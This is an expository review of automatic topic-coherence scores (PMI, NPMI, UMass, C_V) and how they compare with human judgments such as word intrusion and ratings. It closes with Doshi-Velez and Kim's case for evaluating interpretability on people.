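Suppose one word appears in 1% of windows, another in 2%, and both in 0.2%. If the words occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, of windows. They appear together ten times as often as that, so their PMI, using natural logarithms, is log 10 = 2.30. Dividing by −log 0.002 = 6.21 gives an NPMI of about 0.37.

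Two rare words might each appear in 0.01% of windows and appear together in 0.005%. They appear together 5,000 times as often as expected, so their PMI is 8.52. Dividing by −log 0.00005 = 9.90 gives an NPMI of about 0.86.

Some of this difference is justified, because each of the rare words appears in half of the windows that contain the other, whereas the common words overlap much less. A pair of common words with the same overlap as the rare pair would show the effect of rarity alone. If each word appeared in 1% of windows and both appeared together in 0.5%, their PMI would be 3.91 and their NPMI 0.74. The rare pair has more than twice that PMI, but its NPMI is only about a sixth higher, so normalising reduces the advantage of rare words without removing it.

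Rare words also have unreliable counts. If two words each occur only once in a billion-word collection and happen to appear next to each other, their NPMI is about 0.99, almost the highest possible score.

Normalising usually helps a little. In the study by Aletras and Stevenson, it raised the correlation with ratings by 0.03 in each of the three collections, for example from 0.71 to 0.74 for the *New York Times* topics.

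### The UMass score

In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (2011), Mimno, Wallach and colleagues wanted a score that needed no outside text such as Wikipedia. They worked with 300,000 abstracts of grants and journal papers from the US National Institutes of Health. In their experience, a few nonsensical topics were enough to make users distrust a whole model.

Two experts in neurological disease judged 148 topics, calling 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. Neither expert called a topic good that the other called bad. They saw much more than Newman's raters did, including thirty top words per topic, common phrases, and the titles of the grants and papers in which the topic was most prominent. The most frequent fault they recorded in the flawed topics was "chaining", in which one word links two separate ideas. For example, *acids* goes with both *fatty* and *nucleic*, which have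 little to do with each other.

Words from different ideas should rarely occur in the same document, and the score, now usually called UMass, uses this fact. It takes the top words in order of probability and pairs each word with every word ranked above it. The score for a topic is the sum over these pairs of

log [ (D(lower word, higher word) + 1) / D(higher word) ]

where D is the number of documents that contain the given word or words. The fraction is roughly the probability of finding the lower word in a document that contains the higher one. The 1 prevents the logarithm of zero when two words never meet. Most scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

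One bad topic in the study began *aging, lifespan, globin*. *Aging* appears in 487 documents, *lifespan* in 122, and both in 53, so this pair contributes log(54/487) = −2.20. The blood protein *globin* never appears with either word, so its pairs contribute log(1/487) = −6.19 and log(1/122) = −4.80, and the three words together score −13.19. When two words never appear together, the penalty depends on how common the word higher in the list is. *Globin* and *longevity*, which is further down the list, never appear together either, but they contribute only log(1/39) = −3.66 because *globin* appears in just 39 documents.

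The UMass score separated good topics from flawed ones fairly well. In a random pair of one good and one flawed topic, the good topic has the better score 87% of the time. The figure was 79% for topic size (the number of words in the collection that the model assigned to the topic) and 64% for PMI. The experts had called 18 of the 20 best-scoring topics good. One of the other two combined *cortex* and *fmri*, which often appear in the same documents although one is a part of the brain and the other a method of scanning it.

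UMass did much worse in later tests. Aletras and Stevenson found that its correlation with human ratings was −0.39 for the *New York Times* topics, 0.34 for the newsgroups and −0.40 for genomics. One likely reason is that the experts in the original study had also considered whether a topic's documents were about the idea its words suggested. UMass is computed from those same documents, so it was more likely to match the experts' judgments than the ratings of people who saw only ten words.

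Mimno and colleagues also changed LDA to favour words that occur in the same documents. The new model's topics had clearly better UMass scores. The experts marked 13.5% of them as bad, compared with 16.5% for ordinary LDA, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### C_V

PMI, NPMI and UMass are all based on whether two words occur together, so they can miss a connection between words that rarely do. *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures* (Röder, Both and Hinneburg, 2015) gives the example of two competing car brands. Few texts mention both, but each brand often occurs with words like *road* and *speed*. Aletras and Stevenson had already compared words by the other words they occur with, and Röder and colleagues developed this idea into a score called C_V.

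The calculation starts with the NPMI of every pair of top words, estimated from Wikipedia with a window of 110 words. Each top word's NPMI values with all the top words, including itself, form a vector. Adding these vectors gives one vector for the whole topic. The score is the average cosine similarity between the individual vectors and the topic's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

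For example, suppose a topic consists of the words *dog*, *cat* and *tax*, where *dog* and *cat* have an NPMI of 0.5 and the other pairs have an NPMI of 0. A word's NPMI with itself is always 1, so the vectors are (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their sum is (1.5, 1.5, 1). The cosine with this sum is 0.86 for *dog* and *cat* and 0.43 for *tax*. The average, 0.71, is the topic's C_V. If all three pairs had an NPMI of 0.5, C_V would be 0.94.

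If the three words were unrelated, C_V would still be 0.58, because each word matches itself. It would be 0.45 for five unrelated words and 0.32 for ten. A C_V of 0.4 is therefore a poor score for a list of ten words, and scores for lists of different lengths are not comparable. Real scores fit this arithmetic. Among 200 topics from Wikipedia, Röder and colleagues report a best score of 0.94, for a topic that begins *company, sell, corporation, own*, and a worst of 0.27, for one that begins *mark, paul, heart, take*.

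C_V came from a search through 237,912 combinations of formulas and settings for the one that best matched human ratings. Each combination's score was its average Pearson correlation with the ratings across six sets of topics, including those of Aletras and Stevenson. With Wikipedia as the reference collection, the averages were as follows:

| Score | Three sets with ten top words | Three sets with five top words | All six sets |
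|---|---|---|---|
| C_V | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| NPMI | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| PMI | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| UMass | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The winner of such a large search will probably score better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Röder and colleagues repeated the search six times, leaving out a different set each time, and C_V or a close variant always won, so no single set decided the choice. But they ranked the formulas by their results on the remaining five sets, so they did not measure how well a formula chosen on five sets would do on the sixth.

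### Settings that change a score

Two researchers can both use the name "NPMI" or "UMass" for quite different numbers. For example, UMass had a correlation of −0.40 with human ratings of the genomics topics in the earlier study. Using the same topics and ratings, Röder and colleagues got 0.44 with counts from Wikipedia and 0.51 with counts from the genomics papers. They suggest that differences in text preparation or in the version of Wikipedia may explain why some of their results differ from the earlier ones. The two studies also used different correlation coefficients, but that alone is unlikely to have reversed the sign.

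The reference collection often matters most. For the newsgroup topics, NPMI correlated with ratings at 0.78 using counts from Wikipedia and 0.49 using counts from the newsgroups themselves. A model can pick up a quirk of the collection it was trained on, and counts from that same collection will then give the resulting topics high scores. When Lau and Baldwin scored Wikipedia topics with counts from Wikipedia, the correlation between NPMI and human ratings was close to zero. Some topics were mostly leftover formatting tags, which meant nothing to readers but scored very high because they nearly always occur together. Counts from the *New York Times* raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.59.

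An outside collection isn't always better, though. For the genomics topics, NPMI did slightly better with counts from the genomics papers (0.63) than with Wikipedia (0.59), and PMI did much better (0.62 compared with 0.48). This may be because technical words are too rare in a general encyclopedia.

The size of the window determines which words count as occurring together. A ten-word window mostly finds words from the same phrase or sentence, while UMass counts two words as occurring together even if they are at opposite ends of a document. Röder and colleagues found that windows wider than Newman's worked better. PMI did best at 70 words, and NPMI and C_V did well at any width above 50. Counting windows is slower than counting documents. Scoring 100 topics took over five minutes with C_V and 14 seconds with UMass.

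Researchers also have to decide how many top words to score. Lau and Baldwin had workers rate 600 topics four times, using the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 words. Ratings fell slightly as the lists grew, from an average of 2.42 to 2.29 for the Wikipedia topics, because some topics start with five excellent words and then get worse. Ratings for different lengths correlated at about 0.84, so topics that people liked at five words were usually ones they liked at twenty.

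Lau and Baldwin varied the list length for the same topics and found only small differences for NPMI. With counts from the other collection, NPMI's correlation with ratings was 0.59 at five words and 0.58 at ten for Wikipedia, and 0.62 at five and 0.68 at ten for news. Röder and colleagues concluded from the gap in their results that short lists are harder to score, but their five-word and ten-word lists came from different topics.

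They recommend averaging over all four lengths, which raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.71. Part of this gain may come from averaging the human ratings as well, rather than from the formula. Each topic's human score was then based on about 36 ratings instead of nine, so it contained less random error.

The last setting is the smoothing constant, a small number added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In the UMass example, *aging* and *globin* never appear together, and the pair contributes −6.19 to the score with a constant of 1. With a constant of 10⁻¹², it contributes −33.8, while the contribution of *aging* and *lifespan* hardly changes. A single pair that never appears together can therefore outweigh all the good pairs in a topic when the constant is tiny.

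The choice of constant can change which model looks better. In *Exploring Topic Coherence over many models and many topics*, Stevens, Kegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) compared LDA with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates the table of word counts by multiplying two smaller tables with no negative numbers. They fitted both to 92,600 *New York Times* articles. With a constant of 1, the two methods had about the same average coherence. With a constant of 10⁻¹², the average for matrix factorisation fell steeply as the number of topics grew. Its best topics were still as good as LDA's, but it also produced many topics with unrelated words, which the larger constant had hidden.

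### Whole models and single topics

Lau and colleagues also automated word intrusion, using Chang and colleagues' 2009 data, with nine models for Wikipedia and nine for the *New York Times*. For each of the six words, they computed its association with the other five, using PMI or NPMI and the probability of each word given the other. A ranking program learned from these numbers which word was most likely to be the intruder. Like the program Bhatia and colleagues trained for topic intrusion, it was trained without human answers. The share of intruders it found is an automatic counterpart of model precision.

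They also paid workers to rate the same topics from 1 to 3, with the intruders removed, and collected about eight ratings per topic. They then compared both human tests with the formulas and with each other, both for single topics and for whole models, averaging over all of a model's topics. The table gives Pearson correlations, using word counts from the same kind of text as the topics.

| Comparison | Models, Wikipedia | Models, news | Topics, Wikipedia | Topics, news |
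|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic and human word intrusion | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| NPMI and human ratings | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| PMI and human ratings | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Human ratings and human word intrusion | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The correlations for whole models are mostly very high, but each is based on only nine models. If the nine were a random sample, an observed correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.98. The models also differed a good deal in type and in number of topics, so a score that distinguishes them may not show which of two similar models is better.

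The correlations for single topics are more relevant to someone who wants to remove the bad topics from a model. NPMI predicted the ratings as well as a person did. Its correlations were 0.64 and 0.74, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 between a single rater and the other raters. The word intrusion program did worse than people. When the researchers split the workers' answers for each topic into two random halves, the halves correlated at 0.74 for Wikipedia and 0.77 for news.

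The last row of the table shows that ratings and word intrusion results often differ for the same topic, even when people do both tasks. People gave a high rating to a topic about companies that included the word *loch*. In the intrusion test, many of them picked *loch* instead of the planted word, and the topic's model precision was only 0.25. The odd word sharply lowered the intrusion score, as *taxis* did for the topic about Congress, but it hardly affected the rating. A possible explanation comes from *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), a study of how people interpret topics. Its participants tended to settle on a few salient words and then adjust their interpretation to fit the others, so a rater who has already thought of "business" can easily overlook *loch*.

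Some topics also passed the intrusion test but were rated poorly. Every worker found the intruder in *choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist*, presumably *unionist*, but the topic got a very low rating because the other words have no common subject. Mimno and colleagues saw the same thing when they gave the intrusion test to ten more experts. One of their chained topics joined words about cannabis to *cxcr4*, an unrelated receptor, through the word *receptors*. Eight of the ten experts identified *virus* as the intruder, although the earlier experts had judged the topic to be of low quality. Across all the topics, success at finding intruders was a worse predictor of bad topics than the UMass score or even topic size. However, Mimno and colleagues drew their intruders at random from the words in the whole collection, so some may have been too easy to spot.

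## Where automatic coherence scores and people disagree

The studies that linked automatic coherence scores to human judgment mostly used LDA and other models of its generation. Developers of newer models later began using the scores in place of human judgments. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than those of earlier models, but none included human judgments of the topics.

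Many of the papers also gave too little detail for a reader to interpret their scores. Twenty-six used NPMI, but only ten of the forty named the reference collection they used for word counts. Several counted two words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, although nobody had compared NPMI scores calculated that way with human judgments.

Hoyle and colleagues had two reasons to doubt that the earlier correlations between NPMI and human judgments still held. First, topics from neural models often have much higher NPMI scores than the topics people judged in earlier studies. For example, a neural topic beginning *spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae* scored 0.46, while an LDA topic beginning *album, band, music, song, released* scored 0.29. Nobody knew whether readers would find the topic about fungi more coherent. Second, many neural models use word vectors,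 which capture much of the same information about co-occurrence as NPMI. Such a model could produce high-scoring topics without helping readers understand the documents better.

### A winner by NPMI but not by people

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models. The Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE) resembles LDA in structure but uses a neural network to find the topics, and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM) builds its topics from word vectors. The researchers fitted each model with 50 topics to 28,500 Wikipedia articles and to 273,000 *New York Times* articles. They tried many settings and kept the version of each model with the highest NPMI.

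At least fifteen crowd workers judged each topic on each of two tasks. In the word intrusion task, they saw five of the topic's top ten words and an intruder word. In the rating task, they saw all ten words and rated how related the words were on a three-point scale.

D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. People's judgments didn't support that ranking, since D-VAE did better on word intrusion, LDA did better on ratings, and the differences were small. Average ratings for all the models were between 2.5 and 2.8, and average model precision was between 0.7 and 0.8. Fitting D-VAE to the Wikipedia articles took about 45 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for LDA, so a developer who followed NPMI would have chosen a much slower model without good evidence that readers preferred its topics.

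For single topics, the scores agreed moderately with the workers' judgments. NPMI, calculated with word counts from Wikipedia, had a Spearman correlation with ratings of 0.48 for the *Times* topics and 0.41 for the Wikipedia topics. Its correlations with word intrusion were 0.43 and 0.36, and C_V did about as well. Lau and colleagues had found correlations of 0.64 and 0.74 between NPMI and ratings, though they used Pearson's coefficient and older models.

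To estimate how often an automatic score wrongly favours one model over another, Hoyle and colleagues drew two random sets of 50 topics from a collection's 150 topics and treated them as the output of two different models. They tested whether the sets differed significantly in their automatic scores and in their human scores, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. They counted a false discovery when one set had significantly higher automatic scores but people did not find it meaningfully better. They ignored differences in human scores smaller than about two or three incoherent topics in fifty would cause.

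The best result was for C_V compared with ratings, where 19% of the differences that the score indicated were false. For NPMI, the figure ranged from 31% to 48%, depending on the task and the word counts. When NPMI indicated no meaningful difference between two sets, people found one in roughly half to three quarters of cases.

These error rates may not apply to published comparisons. Two random sets from the same pool probably differ less than two competing models would, and false discoveries make up a larger share of the results when there are fewer real differences. The test of the human scores also treated every answer as a separate observation, although different people's answers about the same topic tend to be similar. This makes small differences in human scores look significant too often, which would inflate the number of differences that NPMI appeared to miss.

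Researchers have drawn different lessons from the study. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces another neural topic model, leaves out PMI and UMass because Hoyle and colleagues found that they correlated weakly with human judgment. It keeps NPMI and C_V, claiming that they "strongly correlate with human judgment", but the correlations above don't support so strong a claim. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) reports NPMI, C_V and UMass because they are still widely used, but acknowledges their limits and adds judgments by a language model.

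### Specialised collections

Most of the evidence for the scores comes from news and encyclopedia articles, but researchers apply them to much more specialised texts. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025), for example, uses C_V on Italian Supreme Court judgments because the score is "known to correlate well" with human interpretability. Studies of political tweets and philosophy journals suggest that this assumption is risky.

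*Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* (Doogan and Buntine, 2021) used 123,629 tweets about Australian politics to compare LDA with MetaLDA, a variant that uses word vectors and allows some topics to be much larger than others. Four Australian researchers from across the political spectrum read the top ten words of each topic and wrote a label, or "NA" if they could not think of one. They labelled 130 topics from each of six combinations of model and dataset, giving 3,120 responses.

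None of the coherence scores correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic or with how often their labels agreed. The topic *red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron* had the ninth-highest NPMI of 60 topics, but the experts could not label it. However, these human measures were coarse, which makes a correlation harder to detect. With four experts, the number who can label a topic has only five possible values.

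Which model had the higher NPMI also depended on which topics Doogan and Buntine counted. LDA scored higher when they averaged over all topics, but MetaLDA scored higher when they counted only the best half. By C_V, the best number of topics was 50 for LDA and 200 for MetaLDA.

NPMI did better in one case, when it used counts from 760,000 Australian news articles. For the top quarter of LDA topics, it correlated at 0.83 with how well the label for a topic's words matched a label based on its tweets. But this group had only about 15 topics, and the researchers tested many such combinations. For another small group, the same score correlated strongly in the wrong direction, with higher scores for topics whose tweets were harder to label.

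Prouteau and colleagues found a sharper conflict in a study of 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. They tested 18 topic models, six kinds with about 10, 25 and 50 topics each. Five of their ten philosophy students did the word intrusion task, in which they saw a topic's top four words and an intruder. The researchers chose intruders that were about as frequent as the topic's own words. The students agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.69).

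Top2Vec places words and documents in the same vector space, finds clusters of documents and takes the words closest to the centre of each cluster. CFMF also clusters documents but chooses the words that distinguish each cluster from the others. CFMF-emb does the same with document vectors from a language model.

| Kind of model | C_V with about 10, 25 and 50 topics | Rank by C_V | Rank by word intrusion |
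|---|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72, 0.79, 0.80 | 1 | 6 |
| CFMF | 0.69, 0.72, 0.72 | 2 | 5 |
| CFMF-emb | 0.67, 0.69, 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.59, 0.65, 0.67 | 4 | 3 |
| BERTopic | 0.52, 0.58, 0.62 | 5 | 1 |
| LDA | 0.47, 0.54, 0.55 | 6 | 4 |

The students found the intruder 90% of the time for BERTopic but only 69% of the time for Top2Vec, the lowest rate of the six kinds of model, even though Top2Vec had the highest C_V at every size. The rank correlation between C_V and the students' accuracy is −0.6. With only six kinds of model, about a quarter of random orderings would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so the result does not show that C_V is generally misleading.

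As the number of topics grew, C_V rose or stayed level, while success at word intrusion usually fell. For BERTopic, success dropped from 100% with 10 topics to 82% with 54.

Prouteau and colleagues computed C_V from word co-occurrence counts in the journals, which can raise the scores of topics that reflect quirks of the collection. They suggest that scores based on a general source might have matched the students' answers better.

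### Word lists made without a topic model

The strongest evidence for the scores comes from Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models*. They suspected that earlier studies disagreed because each had used topics from a few particular models, so they instead made word lists directly from three large collections: Wikipedia, medical articles and abstracts of science papers.

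The researchers first computed the NPMI of every pair of words. To make a coherent list, they started with a random word and added random words whose NPMI with every word already on the list was above a threshold, such as 0.1, until there were ten. They used pairs with middling or low values to make less coherent lists, and also included some lists of completely random words.

Forty participants, most of them university students or graduates, judged 800 lists in eight groups of five people. They sorted the ten words on each list into sets that belonged together and marked any word that didn't fit. Sorting gives more information than a single rating or a choice of intruder. Ten words make 45 pairs, so a person who sorts them into a set of six and a set of four puts 15 + 6 = 21 pairs together, or 47%. The researchers averaged this percentage over the five people who saw each list and compared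 the average with the automatic scores.

The average Spearman correlation with counts from Wikipedia was 0.62 for NPMI, 0.65 for C_V and 0.33 for UMass. For NPMI, it fell to 0.43 with counts from the medical articles and 0.30 with counts from the science abstracts, although most participants had a background in science. Lim and Lauw later reanalysed the answers in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations* (2024). They included rare pairs of words, used a ten-word window throughout and left out one group with unusually low correlations. The average correlations then rose to 0.69 for both NPMI and C_V and 0.58 for UMass.

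These results support using NPMI or C_V with Wikipedia counts to separate good word lists from bad ones. They are less relevant to choosing between two good topic models, whose scores may all fall within a narrow range. Suppose NPMI and human judgment correlate at 0.69 over the full range of lists. For a set of topics with half the spread in NPMI and the same amount of error in people's judgments, the correlation would fall to about 0.43. That is close to what Hoyle and colleagues found, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

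Lim and Lauw also used only words from the 20,000 most common in English. This made the task fairer for the participants, but it left out the technical terms and names that neural models often put in their topics.

### Faults in the scores

When a score and people disagree, the score may be wrong, the people may lack the knowledge to judge the topic, or the task may not measure what a researcher wants to know.

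Lim and Lauw found a fault in C_V caused by the smoothing constant. If none of the words on a list ever occur together, they all have similar negative NPMI values, and C_V treats this similarity as a sign of coherence.

For example, suppose ten words each appear in 0.1% of windows and never appear together. With a constant of 10⁻¹², each pair has an NPMI of −0.5. The list's C_V is 0.61, about the same as for a list in which every pair has an NPMI of 0.12. Ten words that occur independently have a C_V of 0.32.

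The effect is worse in a version of C_V that squares the NPMI values, because the negative values become positive. Across the lists that Lim and Lauw scored with Wikipedia counts, this version correlated with NPMI at −0.59. When they set NPMI to 0 for word pairs that never occur together, the correlation rose to 0.94. A popular software package squared the values by default until September 2022, so older C_V scores may not be comparable with newer ones.

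NPMI can also be low when people easily see how a topic's words are related. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, every worker found the intruder for an LDA topic with the words *city, mayor, state, new_york, new_york_city, officials, county, yesterday, governor*. The topic's NPMI was only 0.09. Another topic, *medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients*, had an average rating of 2.8 out of 3 and an NPMI of 0.13. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that such words may be related without often appearing within ten words of each other. A wider window may not solve the problem, because Lim and Lauw found almost no difference between windows of 10 and 110 words.

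Topics that change over time are even harder to score automatically. A topic about digital technology might consist of *desktop*, *computer* and *software* at first and *smartphone*, *app* and *cloud* later. In *When Lexical Change Misleads*, Karakkaparambil James (2026) compared a coherence score for such topics with the average ratings of three people. Across six combinations of model and collection, the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.61. Each combination had only 20 topics, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

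### Judges who do not know the words

Neither NPMI nor C_V depends on whether a reader knows the words. Hoyle and colleagues asked workers whether they were familiar with most of the words in each question. Workers said yes more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only about 70% of the time for D-VAE, the model with the highest NPMI. Topics with higher NPMI or C_V generally had fewer familiar words, with a correlation of −0.29. People who did not know the words in a topic about fungi gave it an average rating of 2.1, compared with 2.6 from those who did.

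Some of the disagreement between automatic scores and people came from people judging words they did not know. When the researchers removed those answers, D-VAE's human scores improved considerably. The correlation between ratings and NPMI computed from Wikipedia counts rose from 0.48 to 0.59 for the *Times* topics and from 0.41 to 0.51 for the Wikipedia topics.

But removing these answers did not make the scores reliable for choosing models. The lowest false discovery rate fell only from 19% to 16%, and some rates rose. The rate for NPMI and word intrusion on the *Times* topics, using Wikipedia counts, rose from 34% to 46%.

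Judges may also know a topic's words without knowing the field. The philosophy students in Prouteau and colleagues' study had training in the journals' subject, but their answers still conflicted with C_V. Undergraduates may miss distinctions that a specialist would see, so the study does not rule out a lack of expertise as a cause. But it makes a complete lack of background in the subject less likely to be the only cause.

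To test the effect of expertise, Lim and Lauw identified 12 of their 40 participants as likely experts in fields that the science abstracts covered. The experts' groupings were not significantly closer to the word counts from those abstracts than other people's were. However, the study used only common words, so experts had little chance to use what they knew.

They also argue that participants' English mattered, since the group with the lowest correlations had rated its own English lowest. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They report that a group's average English rating explains almost 99% of the variation in its correlation with NPMI, but they forced the fitted line through zero, which makes the fit look good even when the two are barely related. The ordinary correlation across the eight groups, calculated from their published figures, is about 0.64, or about 0.26 without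 the group with the unusual results.

### Faults in the human tasks

Some topics make sense only to people who know where the words came from. In the study by Hoyle and colleagues, one LDA topic from the *Times* consisted of *bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks*. These words come from property listings, but someone who doesn't know that may not understand why *taxes* and *bath* belong together. Only 23% of workers found the intruder, little better than the 17% expected from guessing. The workers had read a short description of the newspaper, but it did not mention property listings.

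As Lau and colleagues had found, the intruder and rating tasks can also give conflicting results for the same topic. One topic from death notices contained the words *condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors, heartfelt, deepest, esteemed*. Its average rating was 2.6, but only 23% of workers found the intruder, and many may have picked *board_of_directors* instead. A topic of financial abbreviations such as *inc*, *6mo*, *otc* and *qtr* had an average rating of only 1.6, although 77% found the intruder. A score that matches people's judgments on one task will therefore sometimes fail to match them on the other.

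Even the number of points on a rating scale affects how well ratings and automatic scores agree. When Hoyle and colleagues used five points instead of three, with the same topics and formula, the correlation between ratings and NPMI computed from Wikipedia counts fell from 0.48 to 0.37 for the *Times* topics and from 0.41 to 0.21 for the Wikipedia topics.

Doogan and Buntine object that ratings ask people to guess how easily they could label a topic, and that people are poor at predicting their own performance. They had experts write labels instead, which is closer to what researchers do with topics. But a clear label can still be wrong. The experts labeled *law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation* "Gun control", while the tweets were about a law against foreign interference. People who see only the words cannot notice such a mistake, which is a reason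 to also show judges the documents.

Word intrusion results also depend on the choice of intruder, as Chang and colleagues suspected for CTM. Prouteau and colleagues used word vectors to measure how similar each intruder was to the topic's top words. Students identified the intruder less often when it was more similar, but the correlation was only −0.145, so similarity accounted for about 2% of the variation between questions.

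To correct for this, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted students' success from the intruder's similarity, and then scored each question by how far its result was above or below the line. The correction lowered BERTopic's score by 1.35 percentage points, because its intruders had been relatively easy, and raised the score of CFMF-emb, whose intruders had been harder. It did not change the ranking of the six kinds of model. Top2Vec's intruders had also been relatively easy, so hard intruders cannot explain its poor result. The researchers recommend controlling for similarity when choosing the intruders, which would make the correction unnecessary.

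Word intrusion also does not penalise a model for near-duplicate topics. The usual automatic check for these is topic diversity, the number of distinct words among all the topics' top words divided by the total number of top words. This measure would count *doctor* and *physician* as completely different, although a reader might see two topics containing them as the same. The other five students therefore did topic word mixing, which tests whether people can tell a model's topics apart.

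In this task, students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. Half of the questions showed the top eight words of a single topic. The others showed the top four words from each of two especially similar topics, which the researchers had chosen for that similarity. Four words were always in bold. In a mixed list, these were the words from one of the topics, and in a single-topic list they were chosen at random. The students could then judge whether the bold words differed in subject from the rest, without having to work out the groups themselves.

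The students' answers to the 467 questions agreed much less than in word intrusion, with a kappa of 0.27. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases people find with the share of their reports that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Top2Vec did best with 0.80, followed by CFMF-emb with 0.75. Top2Vec also had the highest topic diversity, between 0.98 and 1. But the automatic score did not always match the human results, since CFMF-emb did better than CFMF on the human task despite having lower diversity.

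Topic word mixing results depend on coherence as well as distinctness. If a single topic's words have little in common, people may think they come from two topics, which can lower the result. This makes it surprising that Top2Vec was best at word mixing and worst at word intrusion. Its topics may have been far enough apart for students to separate them even when individual words seemed out of place. BERTopic was best at word intrusion and worst at word mixing, so a researcher choosing between the two would have to decide whether coherence or distinctness mattered more.

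## The argument for testing interpretability on people

Comparing a coherence score with people's answers makes sense only if those answers are the standard. Topic-model researchers mostly assumed that they are. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued for using human judgment as the standard throughout machine learning, not only for topic models.

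At the time, researchers usually supported a claim of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models, such as decision trees or weighted sums with few non-zero weights, to be interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim found both approaches reasonable but thought they relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers cannot use that standard to decide whether two decision trees are equally interpretable, or whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

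### From a definition to an experiment

The argument starts from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of an interpretable system as one that can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". Interpretability in this sense depends on the reader as well as the model. For example, a specialist may understand a list of weights for twenty blood tests that would be meaningless to the patient.

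According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, because mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the system works. Interpretability is needed when a system's formal objective leaves out something that matters, which they call incompleteness. For example, a clinical system might choose the treatments that best control cholesterol, even if patients are unlikely to stick to them. A score computed from the objective cannot show what the objective omits, so someone has to examine the system's reasoning, which they can do only if they understand it.

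Researchers have to observe people to find out whether they understand something. The number of nodes in a decision tree is a property of the tree, so it is evidence of interpretability only if researchers also find that people follow small trees better than large ones.

The conclusion depends heavily on the word "human" in the definition. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes models designed for AI agents to read and uses language models as the test subjects, since that purpose doesn't require human participants. The paper acknowledges it is unclear how well such tests measure interpretability for people.

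The argument also doesn't require a new experiment for every model. If people can reliably follow trees with ten nodes, a faster method for fitting ten-node trees doesn't need another test on people. It is harder to judge how far earlier evidence applies to other kinds of models, as the use of coherence scores on neural topic models showed.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, and ask researchers to choose the level that matches their claim.

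Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on its intended users doing their real task. Researchers might have doctors diagnose patients with and without a model's explanations, and count how many of the model's errors the doctors catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing the explanations with ones written by people. Such studies give the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful. However, experts' time is expensive, and a result for doctors reading chest scans may not apply to other users or even other doctors.

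Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but a simplified task. For example, participants without special training might have ten seconds to read an explanation in one of two formats, so researchers can see which works better under time pressure. Such studies are much cheaper and let researchers vary one factor at a time. But they do not show that an explanation would help a doctor make better decisions, and whether results on simplified tasks predict this has to be tested separately.

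Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal proxy, such as the number of non-zero weights in a model. NPMI and the other automatic coherence scores are proxies of this kind. Once a researcher has the formula, scoring another model takes almost no effort. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite the argument that small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. But a good score shows only that the model has the formal property, so Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once human studies have validated them. They also accept proxies for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

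To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people did the task with that method. Statistical analysis of the table could reveal which factors make tasks alike, perhaps the time available or the user's expertise, and so help predict which method would suit a new task. Even ten tasks and ten methods would require a hundred application-grounded results. They acknowledge the expense and suggest first testing guesses about these factors in cheaper, human-grounded experiments.

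The table assumes that a method gives everyone the same explanation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, that a language model should explain itself in conversation and adapt to what the user seems to understand. They say this method is difficult to evaluate because the user's replies become part of it.

### Three simplified tasks, and whether word intrusion is one of them

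Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for human-grounded studies. Suppose a model approves a loan when the applicant's monthly income is at least three times their monthly debt payments.

- In a **binary forced choice**, participants see two explanations of the same decision and pick the better one.
- In **forward simulation**, or a prediction test, they see an explanation and an applicant, say with an income of $3,000 and payments of $1,200, and predict the model's decision. The right answer is "refused", even if this applicant would in fact have repaid the loan.
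- In **counterfactual simulation**, they see the refusal as well and say what would reverse it. Cutting the payments to $1,000 would work, and so would raising the income to $3,600. Researchers can check any answer by running the model on the changed application.

The forced choice is quick, but it has no right answer and records only a preference. In the other two tasks, the model's behaviour determines which answers are right.

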